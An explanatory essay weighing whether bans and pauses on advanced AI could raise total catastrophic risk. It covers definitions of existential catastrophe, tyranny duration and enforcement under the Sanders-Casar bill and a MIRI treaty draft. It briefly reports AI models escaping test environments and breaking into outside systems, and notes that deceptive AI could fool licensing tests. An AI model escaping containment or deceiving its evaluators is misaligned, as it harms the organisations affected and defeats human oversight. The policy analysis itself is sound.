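# Whether restrictive AI policies can themselves increase catastrophic social risk

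## What does it mean to say that restricting AI could be dangerous?

A restrictive AI policy is a rule that forbids, caps, delays or licenses the building or use of AI systems. People who propose such rules mostly want to prevent a catastrophe. They expect AI companies to build systems that nobody can control, and some think human extinction is a real possibility. Many of their critics also think AI is dangerous but object to the rules. A state with enough power to stop anyone from training an AI system could use that power for other purposes, and a halt that ends badly could leave the world in more danger than no halt at all. The debate was mostly among specialists when Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* surveyed it in 2023, but lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom have now introduced bills to ban the most powerful kind of AI.

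### Terms, and the case for restrictions

*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Lawmakers need a more testable definition but have not agreed on one. The American bill covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the sponsors' press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold by including systems that "match or exceed" people. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the British bill as covering any AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralise, displace or circumvent the authorities. That definition does not mention intelligence,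 so a very good hacking system might in principle meet it without being good at much else.

*Compute* is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Regulators like to target it because chips are easier to track than ideas. *Misalignment* is when an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. A *pause* halts some AI development until a set date or until a condition is met, while a *ban* is a prohibition with no set end.

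The word "pause" has caused a fair amount of confusion because people use it for different policies, so a warning that "a pause" would be dangerous means little unless it is clear which one is meant. In the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten describes, proposals ranged from the voluntary six-month pause requested in an open letter with thousands of signatures, to a halt until a regulator existed, to a total stop. David Manheim, who took part and favoured a version with a regulator, came away thinking that many opponents had attacked something supporters never suggested.

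The case for restrictions starts from misalignment, and events in 2026 lent it support. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had compromised three organisations. According to Mondaq, a misunderstanding with a contractor had left Anthropic's tests open to the internet. In November the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that it had no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put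 the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, in a post quoted by Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

Some campaigners conclude that slowing down is not enough. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that only a worldwide ban would remove the threat. He founded ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the British bill. Anyone who accepts a number like Hubinger's may think a ban is justified despite almost any harm it might cause, but critics reply that those harms might include a catastrophe.

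### The claim, and two weaker ones

In its strong form the claim is that a policy whose purpose is to prevent catastrophe may raise the *total* chance of catastrophe. Let *a* be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if nobody adopts the policy, and *b* the chance that something else does, such as a tyranny, a war or an engineered disease. Let *a′* and *b′* be the same chances with the policy in force. Leaving aside the small chance that both happen, the policy is dangerous in this sense when

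*a′* + *b′* > *a* + *b*.

Some invented figures show what this demands. Suppose that a ban cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 4% but, through the powers that it creates, raises the chance of other catastrophes from 2% to 5%. The total falls from 12% to 9%. The critics are right that the ban created a new danger, and the ban still made the world safer. Had the chance of other catastrophes risen to 9%, the total would be 13% and the ban would have been a mistake. So it isn't enough to describe a way in which a restriction could end in disaster. Critics also have to argue that this is likely enough to outweigh the protection that the restriction gives. (They have another option, which is to argue that a restriction would raise *a* itself, by making AI more dangerous when it does arrive.)

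People often confuse the claim that restricting AI could be dangerous with the complaint that a restriction would fail. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* mostly argues that a restriction would fail. It points out that five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty was ratified and that four more have acquired them since, and it expects an AI treaty to do no better. If that is right, the treaty would be useless, but that would not by itself change the total chance of catastrophe.

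Predicting that restrictions will fail can even count against the strong claim. Astral Codex Ten calls it "silly" to worry about world dictatorship here, arguing that global treaties usually go wrong because governments don't sign them or because they don't work. A treaty too weak to stop AI is probably also too weak to support a global tyranny. But a failed pause does add danger if only the companies that care about safety obey it, because the others catch up with them.

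The other complaint is that restrictions would delay or prevent large benefits. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of American drug regulation, under which approved medicines are mostly safe and effective but, by the post's estimate, hundreds of thousands of people die because of needless delays. A similar AI regulator might hold back medicine and economic growth for decades. Someone could reasonably oppose restrictions for that reason alone, without believing that they make a catastrophe more likely. There is no sharp line between a very large loss and a catastrophe, however, so a critic who counts enough lost benefits as a disaster can turn this complaint into the strong claim.

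### The bills in Washington and Westminster

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Both versions went to committee and neither has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

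Sanders intends to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the bill cannot proceed otherwise. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also have a separate proposal that, according to Free Beacon, would outlaw building additional AI computing power in the United States.

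November's elections improved the prospects for an AI law, though perhaps not for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. An AI bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, which he thinks is achievable. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House, which he thinks would be hard. President Trump appears to oppose a ban, since his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. In June he created a process for developers to share models with the government before release, which ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes as voluntary. Wiblin sees better odds for measures that both parties like, including tighter controls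 on chip exports to China and, less certainly, a duty to report AI incidents to Congress.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. It is a private member's bill, sponsored by an individual MP rather than the government, and such bills rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that day that the government would not back the bill but was "exploring" narrower action on national security. A week later, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, and that the government did not think it was the right approach.

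The bill's second reading, where MPs debate its principles, was due on 13 November, and Mondaq thought the bill was unlikely to get much further. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, previewed a different debate six days later and called it the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. This suggests that MPs had not debated a ban on the 13th.

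Burnham's position has moved, though not towards a ban. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and he proposed an international agreement for the G20 summit that Britain will host in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails" for the agreement: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The government has also rejected a "kill switch", a power to shut down an AI model in an emergency. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* describes the amendment in which Lord Clement-Jones had proposed such a power as a last resort.

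### From disclosure to a global ban

These proposals differ enormously in what they would stop people from doing. The table puts the main types in order, mildest first.

| Measure | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Developers must tell the authorities about risks and accidents | Mandatory incident reporting to Congress, one of the measures Wiblin discusses |
| Licensing | Developers need official approval for a system | Federal approval before deployment, in the Sanders-Casar bill |
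| Export controls on chips | Sellers may not ship advanced AI chips to certain countries | US controls on sales to China, which Congress may restore and strengthen |
| Cap on compute | Nobody may add computing power beyond a limit | The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposal against new AI computing power |
| National ban | Nobody in the country may build superintelligence | Sobel's bill in Britain |
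| Global ban with limits on research | Nobody anywhere may build it, and some research becomes a crime | The worldwide prohibition that Miotti wants, if it took in the research offences of ControlAI's British draft |

A disclosure duty is the least restrictive policy in the table. It is not strictly a restriction, because a developer who has reported everything may keep building. The other policies are ranked only roughly. Export controls leave domestic companies free to build but severely restrict foreign ones, and a licensing authority that never grants a licence has effectively imposed a ban. A pause could rank almost anywhere, depending on its length and whether the law compels it.

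Proposals for severe measures also tend to include mild ones. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the group's draft of the British law, would impose a disclosure duty by requiring designated suppliers of compute to keep a register of their customers. It would also commit Britain to seeking an international agreement and have ministers prescribe precautions for AI developers. The same bill would criminalize pursuing automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

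The claim that restricting AI could cause a catastrophe becomes more plausible further down the table, because each policy requires the state to have more power over more people and makes mistakes harder to undo. A duty to report accidents requires an office to receive the reports and a penalty for not reporting, and it's hard to see how a would-be tyrant could do much with either. A licensing authority can refuse applicants, and a cap on compute works only if officials know who has the chips. A global ban has to be enforced for as long as it lasts, even in countries that never agreed to it.

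The critics' own positions mostly fit this pattern. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett saw the risk that a pause might last indefinitely as a strong argument against most forms of pause, but he was willing to consider licensing. Quintin Pope, who mainly feared that AI would centralise power, would have supported rules that helped small developers catch up with large ones. Astral Codex Ten raises the concern that the world might never get advanced AI, but allows that short, carefully designed pauses could improve the odds by a lot. The Trump administration is the exception, since it rejects even compulsory licensing, but its stated reasons are about innovation and regulatory burden, so its objection is mainly economic.

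A restriction's severity is only a rough guide to its danger. Pope opposed rules that would leave AI under the control of a few supposedly safe corporations, and a licensing system could do that without banning anything. The six-month pause proposed in the open letter was mild, but most participants in the 2023 debate thought it would do nothing useful or make matters slightly worse.

Most critics of a ban would accept measures such as licensing, but advocates of a ban expect these measures to fail. Licensing protects people only if the regulator can recognise a dangerous system. An AI system that could deceive its examiners would pass the test, and a sufficiently powerful one might do harm during the test. People who expect such systems will see licensing as no protection and accept considerable political danger to get something stronger, while people who think regulators could cope have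 little reason to accept that danger. The disagreement over bans is therefore largely about AI and only partly about governments.

Critics have described five main routes from restriction to disaster: officials could abuse their enforcement powers; control over AI could become concentrated among a few; delay could make the transition to advanced AI more dangerous; countries could come into conflict over the restrictions; and the world could lose protection that AI might have provided against other threats. In the inequality above, a more dangerous transition raises *a*, the chance that AI itself causes the catastrophe. Abuse of power, conflict and lost protection raise *b*, and concentration of control could raise either. A person can accept one route and dismiss another. For example, Astral Codex Ten calls the fear of world dictatorship silly but suggests that without AI, humanity would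 most likely kill itself with synthetic biology.

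## When is a social disaster a catastrophe, and when is it beyond recovery?

Critics of AI restrictions fear outcomes ranging from a few years of heavy-handed policing to a permanent world tyranny. There is no agreed point in that range where "catastrophe" begins. Most definitions come from philosophers comparing threats to humanity as a whole, and they classify a disaster mainly by whether humanity could recover from it.

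### The definitions in use

A *global catastrophe* is very great worldwide harm from which civilisation could still recover. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, from Convergence Analysis, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković described the category only loosely, in terms of serious damage to human well-being. One common threshold is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, points out that Covid exceeds both figures, and that a fixed dollar amount becomes less significant as the world economy grows.

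These thresholds work better for pandemics than for governments. A world police state could imprison hundreds of millions of people while killing fewer than 10 million and keeping the economy growing. It would meet neither threshold, yet nearly everyone would call it a catastrophe.

The more severe category is *existential catastrophe*. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom counted a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as an endurable risk rather than an existential one, because humanity could eventually recover, though he added that many individuals and persecuted groups would not. He also described two kinds of world government that would be existential catastrophes. One uses surveillance or mind control to stop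 technological progress permanently. The other has very advanced technology but allows only a small part of the good it could do, because of mistaken religious or ethical convictions.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) reworded the definition to refer to the loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development", and made the time scale more explicit. A *trans-generational* disaster affects many generations, while a *pan-generational* one affects all or almost all future generations. Only a pan-generational disaster can be existential. A tyranny that lasts 300 years affects about ten generations, so under Bostrom's scheme it is only trans-generational, however cruel it is.

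The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides such catastrophes into three types. In extinction, no humans are left. In an unrecoverable collapse, humans survive without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives in a terrible form that has little or no value and that nobody can change. Ord subdivides dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people in them want things that way. The dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes the type that only some people want as the most familiar and suggests North Korea as a real, if arguable, example.

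A totalitarian government that could last indefinitely is usually called *stable totalitarianism*. Totalitarian governments try to control the whole of their subjects' lives and tolerate no independent organisations. A stable one has also removed the things that normally bring such governments down. Stable totalitarianism is one form of lock-in, a broader term that also covers values or treaties that could become just as hard to change without anyone being oppressed.

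That breadth matters for AI policy, because Ord's definition covers some outcomes without a tyrant. Convergence Analysis quotes his example of "an irrevocable relinquishment of further technology progress", which he would count as an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has achieved so far. A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence might qualify, even if it were popular and democratic, provided that nobody could ever lift it and that most of what the future could be worth depended on the technology. A ban that later generations were free to repeal would not. (Many people would reject the second condition, and Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that such definitions rest on values most people do not hold.)

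### The outcome or the prospects?

Suppose a world government takes power to enforce an AI ban, puts everyone under surveillance, abolishes elections, and falls after 300 years. Whether its takeover was an existential catastrophe depends on two choices that Greaves (2023) sets out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. The first is whether to judge the takeover by how things turned out or by the prospects at the time. The second is whether to define the loss as one of value or of potential.

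The takeover was probably not an existential catastrophe if we judge it by its actual outcome. On this approach, an event counts only if it actually costs humanity a large fraction of the value of its future. If people live on Earth for another billion years, 300 bad years are 0.00003% of the total. If humanity had only 1,000 years left, they would be 30%, still below the 50% or 90% that Greaves suggests as a reasonable reading of "a large fraction". The drawback is that people living under the regime could not have known whether it was an existential catastrophe, because they did not know when it would fall. Greaves also notes the stranger result that helping someone across the road would count as an existential catastrophe if it led, through a long chain of accidents, to a permanent tyranny a century later.

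The alternative is to look at *expected value*, which is the average value of all the possible futures, with each weighted by its probability. Let *V* be the expected value of humanity's future before some event, *W* its expected value if the event happens, and *X* its expected value if humanity instead goes painlessly extinct at once. The event is an existential catastrophe when

*V* − *W* > *α*(*V* − *X*),

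where *α* is the "large fraction", say 0.9. Set *V* at 100 and *X* at 0. If the new government looks almost unbreakable, with a 1% chance that anyone ever overthrows it, and if life under it is worth about as much as no life at all, then *W* is about 1. The loss is 99, which is more than 90, so the takeover was an existential catastrophe even though the government later fell. If the government had looked shaky from the start, with a 90% chance of a full recovery, *W* would be 90 and the loss only 10. The same 300 years would then have been a run of bad luck after a lesser disaster.

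*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposes defining existential catastrophe by expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that humanity could then recover from an existential catastrophe, though this may seem odd. They call the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future. They also accept that two catastrophes can happen in a row. For example, humanity could lose most of its prospects when a tyranny takes over, then most of what was left when the remaining hope of escape disappears.

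Definitions based on potential give a different answer unless "potential" means expected value. If humanity's potential is the best future that remains possible, the takeover did not reduce it, because escape was always possible. Greaves thinks this reading is far too strict, since almost nothing is literally impossible and even extinction would hardly qualify. She also considers measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity behaved as well as it could, but a tyranny would then barely reduce potential, because people who behaved that well would not run one. She concludes that "potential" only works if it means expected value. Ord's wording is partly consistent with this, as he allows for "some remote chance of recovery" in an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's word "permanent" is harder to reconcile with it. As Cotton-Barratt and Ord say, a loss that humanity later recovers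 from wasn't permanent, but it would be wrong to leave out a takeover that people had every reason to prevent.

Lawmakers deciding whether to pass a ban can consider only the prospects, because they cannot wait 300 years to see the outcome.

A definition based on expected value must also specify whose estimate of the prospects counts. In a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", AI has made a world dictatorship impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else reasonably hopes for a successful revolt. Suppose the public puts the chance of permanence at 10% and then discovers the truth. Expected value, on the public's evidence, falls sharply at that point, so a careless definition would count the discovery as the catastrophe, even though it only revealed one. Greaves offers two repairs. One is to consider what the discovery would cause rather than what it would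 indicate. Learning about the lock-in doesn't make the dictatorship any stronger, so it causes no loss. The other is to use the real chances, whatever people believe, and those fell at the takeover. She leans slightly towards the first.

Using real chances helps here because Greaves's version measures the loss between two dates and does not need a single event. Authoritarian drift, in which checks on those in power disappear gradually, may not contain one. If ten emergency laws each removed a fifth of humanity's remaining prospects, no single law would come close to the threshold, but together they would leave only about 11% of the original prospects. Ord deals with slow disasters in a similar way by dating them to the point of no return, which can come long before the worst effects and which, with drift, people might not notice at the time.

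### How long would a tyranny last?

If recoverability depends on the prospects for recovery, it is a matter of degree, and duration is a large part of it. Let *h* be the chance that a regime ends in any given year. If *h* is constant, the regime lasts at least *n* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*n*, and lasts 1/*h* years on average.

A regime can also last until something else kills everybody. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of a world regime that survives for thousands of years until a supervolcano causes human extinction. If *e* is the yearly chance of extinction, the probability that the regime ends before extinction is about *h*/(*h* + *e*). Bostrom mentions that the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed an *e* of 0.1%. The last column of the table uses that figure.

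| Yearly chance of ending (*h*) | Average duration | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 300 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Ends before extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 13% | 0.2% | almost never | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 74% | 37% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 97% | 90% | 9% |

The Stern figure was an assumption for economic modelling, and a world police state might make extinction less likely by preventing wars, or more likely by suppressing warnings. The pattern therefore matters more than the exact numbers. A regime with an *h* of 2% would be horrific, but humanity would very probably outlive it. At 0.01%, humanity has roughly a one in eleven chance of outliving the regime, which most people would probably call unrecoverable, though there is no natural line between the two cases.

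The formula also assumes that *h* never changes. With any fixed *h* above zero, the regime would eventually end, if extinction didn't come first. Bostrom makes a similar point about a civilisation stuck at one level of technology, where something becomes more likely to break the pattern the longer it lasts. A regime has a real chance of lasting forever only if *h* keeps falling. If *h* stays at 0.5%, the regime has almost no chance of lasting 2,000 years. If *h* starts at 0.5% but the regime learns from experience and halves it every century, its chance of lasting forever, leaving extinction aside, is about 37%.

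Being unsure about *h* makes very long tyrannies more likely than the average *h* would suggest. Suppose that a new world regime is equally likely to have an *h* of 2% or of 0.01%. The average is about 1%, and a regime with exactly that *h* would have roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. But averaging the chances of survival in the two cases gives about 45%, nearly all of it from the case where *h* is 0.01%. So we can't conclude much about this regime from the argument that tyrannies usually collapse within a few decades. Critics of AI restrictions need only show a substantial chance that a regime resulting from them would be unusually stable, and defenders have to argue that this chance is small.

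Four things probably affect *h* most, and the first is outside rivals. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and rivals that never invade can still shelter exiles and show people that another way of living is possible. A world government would have no outside rivals, which is the main reason to treat a global tyranny differently from a national one.

Dictatorships are also vulnerable at succession, because a dictator's heirs may be less able or less committed. Francisco Franco died in 1975 after more than three decades in power, and Spain held free elections in 1977. A ruling party with orderly rules for choosing leaders is less vulnerable to this than a single ruler, and a regime that handed decisions to an AI system with fixed goals might not be vulnerable at all.

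Rulers also need soldiers and officials to obey them. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides and the government fell within days. The more people a regime depends on, the more chances there are for some of them to defect, so machines that could do the work of police and troops would lower *h* considerably. A government that obeyed its own AI ban would have to do without the most capable of these machines.

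Surveillance lowers *h* partly by making defection harder, because officials who want to rebel cannot safely find out who else does. Bostrom suggests that pervasive surveillance, combined with drugs or other means of altering people's brains, might make a world regime impossible to overthrow. He also thinks that humanity may one day discover a technology so destructive and so easy to make that only worldwide monitoring or censorship could contain it. But he warns that monitoring on that scale, without adequate safeguards, would create existential risks of its own, including that of "some repressive totalitarian regime".

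### Does "unrecoverable" add anything?

Arepo thinks it is superfluous to sort disasters into recoverable and unrecoverable ones. Anyone comparing disasters has to estimate how likely each one is and how much expected value it would destroy, and that estimate already includes the chance of recovery. Arepo also doubts that any realistic tyranny would look so permanent that people should give up on the long-term future.

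The hypothetical ban in the previous section raised the total chance of catastrophe from 12% to 13%, but that sum treated all catastrophes as equally bad. Suppose the AI catastrophe (10% without the ban, 4% with it) is extinction, while each of the others (2% without, 9% with) leaves an even chance of full recovery and so destroys half as much expected value. The expected loss without the ban is 10 + 1 = 11% of the future's value. With the ban it is 4 + 4.5 = 8.5%, so the ban now looks right.

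Analysts would misjudge the ban if they simply labelled the other catastrophes recoverable or unrecoverable. If they called them unrecoverable and counted them in full, they would reject the ban by 13 to 12. If they called them recoverable and left them out, they would favour it by 4 to 10, which greatly exaggerates its benefit. Arepo is therefore right as far as the calculation goes.

A further argument of Arepo's is less convincing. Ord believes that dystopias must end eventually, and that when they do, humanity is much more likely to fall into extinction or collapse than to rise and fulfil its potential. Arepo infers that most of the loss in an "unrecoverable" dystopia is really a loss from premature extinction, and would classify it that way. The sum may come out the same, but the reclassification obscures when the loss occurs. In the supervolcano example the eruption kills everyone,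 but by then there was little left to save. People who wanted to prevent the loss had to act before the takeover. (Arepo concedes that the argument would not cover a tyranny that ruled the universe until its end, and doubts that Ord thinks one plausible.)

No world regime has ever existed, so there is also no record from which to estimate its *h*. Without good figures, it is useful for a legislator to ask whether anyone could undo a bill, even though the answer is a probability. Societies usually deal with bad laws by noticing the harm and repealing them. Bostrom argues that this approach fails for existential risks because they leave no opportunity to learn from the mistake. It would also fail for a restriction that disabled the means of its own repeal.

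Arepo notes that writers on collapse use "recovery" for anything from rebuilding industry to regaining the ability to settle space. For a tyranny, the natural meaning is that people can again remove their rulers and change their laws. The fall of a regime doesn't guarantee this, because another tyranny or a civil war may follow. If a regime has a 50% chance of ending before extinction, and a decent society follows in half of those cases, the chance of recovery is 25%.

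### Losses that last after a regime falls

Even a full recovery in that sense would not bring back the people the regime killed or return the lost years to those who spent their adult lives under it. Around 60 million people die each year from all causes, so about 3 billion would die during a tyranny that lasted 50 years, the average duration at an *h* of 2%. If the regime also held back medicine, some of them would die of diseases that a freer world might have learned to cure. Languages, religions and small peoples can disappear permanently within a generation.

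Bostrom's definitions deliberately give these losses little weight because he compares them with everything that might happen over millions of years. His 2002 paper also considers the view that a good future must include as many of the people now alive as possible. On that view, he writes, even a smooth transition to advanced technology eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of those people would be dead by then unless medicine had extended their lives. He leaves open whether to accept this view.

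The two ways of counting can give very different results for the same regime. For someone who is 40 at the takeover and has another 40 years to live, the chance that the regime outlasts them is 45% at an *h* of 2%, 96% at 0.1% and 99.6% at 0.01%. Lowering *h* from 0.1% to 0.01% therefore barely changes that person's prospects, but on the assumptions in the table it cuts humanity's chance of outliving the regime from one in two to one in eleven.

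## How much power would it take to enforce a ban?

Some people fear that a ban could end in lasting tyranny because of the powers officials would need to enforce it. Two published texts describe those powers fairly concretely. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply only in the United States, while a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, would apply worldwide.

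### The Sanders-Casar bill

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six of these, according to the libertarian magazine Reason, and any one of them would make a system illegal. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives other examples: helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company.

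The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and people usually measure training compute by counting operations. The pause would begin at once and last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. From then on, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, much as national banks need a federal charter. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit their plans before starting development and seek approval before release.

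The department would keep monitoring systems after approving them. According to the sponsors' press release in Orlando Advocate, it would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage of their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, though only "in some cases", according to the Los Angeles Times. The sponsors compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution. Attempts to get around the rules would also count as violations.

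Much of this resembles what regulators already do with medicines and nuclear power stations. Training at 10^25 operations costs millions of dollars in chip time, so the pause would directly affect only companies and well-funded laboratories. But the new regulator would be a cabinet department, which a president could control much more easily than an independent commission. The president would choose its head, with the Senate's consent, and could dismiss that person at will. The president and the Senate would also partly control when the pause ends. If they never filled the department's senior posts, the pause could last indefinitely without anyone having voted for a ban.

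The magazine Reason objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and the bill lists both abilities as forbidden traits. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether a doubling means that AI "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers systems that automate it.

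The objection seems mostly right, although a press release is not law, and a court might decide that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, which no current system does. If a definition might cover nearly every advanced system, officials have a lot of choice about whom to prosecute. The penalties also cover reckless violations, and recklessness in American criminal law generally means knowingly disregarding a serious risk. An executive who released a model after being warned that it might have one of the six traits could be guilty without having wanted to break the law. The word "possess" is also broad. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download, so it could apply to people who keep a copy of a forbidden model on their own computers.

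Casar now also favours a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. A narrower law would put fewer people at risk of prosecution, but it would need a good definition of recursive self-improvement. The existing bill uses the term once and never defines it. Most AI companies already use AI to write code, so lawmakers would have to specify how much help from AI is too much.

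Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, raises different objections in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He wrote on 3 September, the day the sponsors announced the plan and about three weeks before they introduced the bill. He wants an AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, but he opposes a *permanent* and *unilateral* ban on all research into superhuman AI, which he calls too broad and a guarantee that the United States would fall behind. He also thinks the sponsors underestimate how hard it is to measure what an AI system can do, and that authoritarians could exploit the vagueness.

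The sponsors partly answer the charge of acting alone. Their bill tells the new department to seek international agreements with the State Department's help, and the press release adds export controls. But the American ban would take effect whether or not other countries agreed to one. MIRI's researchers, who want a much wider prohibition than the sponsors do, agree with Marcus about the limits of acting alone. They think a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

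His complaint about permanence needs some qualification, because Congress can repeal any law it passes. The bill would therefore not be unrecoverable in the sense of the previous section. But people who thought superintelligence had become safe would need a new act of Congress, which could mean overcoming a filibuster and possibly a veto. Marcus prefers wording by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, under which developers may build more powerful systems once they show a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that they can keep those systems aligned and under control. This rule would be easier to relax if the science improved, but it would let officials make a decision that the bill reserves for elected lawmakers, and companies with a lot of money at stake would put heavy pressure on those officials.

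### A treaty for the whole world

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, try to close the gap that a national ban leaves. They start from the view in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Their agreement would stop anyone from building it until it could be built safely, a pause that could last for decades.

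The first limits in Scher and colleagues' proposal are on training. A training run of more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and a smaller one would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the American bill's pause begins. Some well-known models from 2025 already exceed it, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they think setting the limits too high would be far worse than setting them too low.

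The second limit would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit would help enforce the first, because 16 H100s running day and night at half their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations.

To enforce these limits, the members would need several kinds of power.

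| Task | Power | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting training | Forbidding large runs, and approving and monitoring medium ones | Authorities of the coalition |
| Finding existing chips | Compulsory reporting, intelligence gathering, monitoring of electricity use, inspections on demand | Intelligence agencies and police in member countries |
| Tracking new chips | Following them from the factory to a monitored site | The coalition, with help from manufacturers |
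| Checking how people use chips | Continuous physical access to data centres | Inspectors |
| Limiting research | Making some AI research illegal, interviewing researchers, hearing whistleblowers | Member governments and the coalition |
| Dealing with countries that refuse | Export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of their projects | Coalition countries |
| Governing the agreement | Changing the rules, including the training limits | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China |

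Scher and colleagues want few members on the Executive Council so that it can change the rules quickly, and they expect it to add other countries with significant power or influence over AI development. Until then, the United States and China would set limits on computing for everyone else. Each would have a strong motive to watch the other, and the agreement gives special weight to their separate efforts to verify compliance. But this would mostly protect each side against secret AI projects. It would do little for a Chinese dissident or an American journalist whose own government misused the information it collected, a danger discussed in the next section.

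A halt works only if it covers every country, so any country that refuses to join is a problem. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. They think most governments would join, because the two countries have so much influence and could offer security and access to AI infrastructure in return. The coalition would then impose sanctions on any country that still refused. If those failed, it would disrupt that country's AI project, which in principle could mean anything from a cyberattack to a military strike. A country might thus face force for developing a technology that its own laws permit, under a treaty it never signed.

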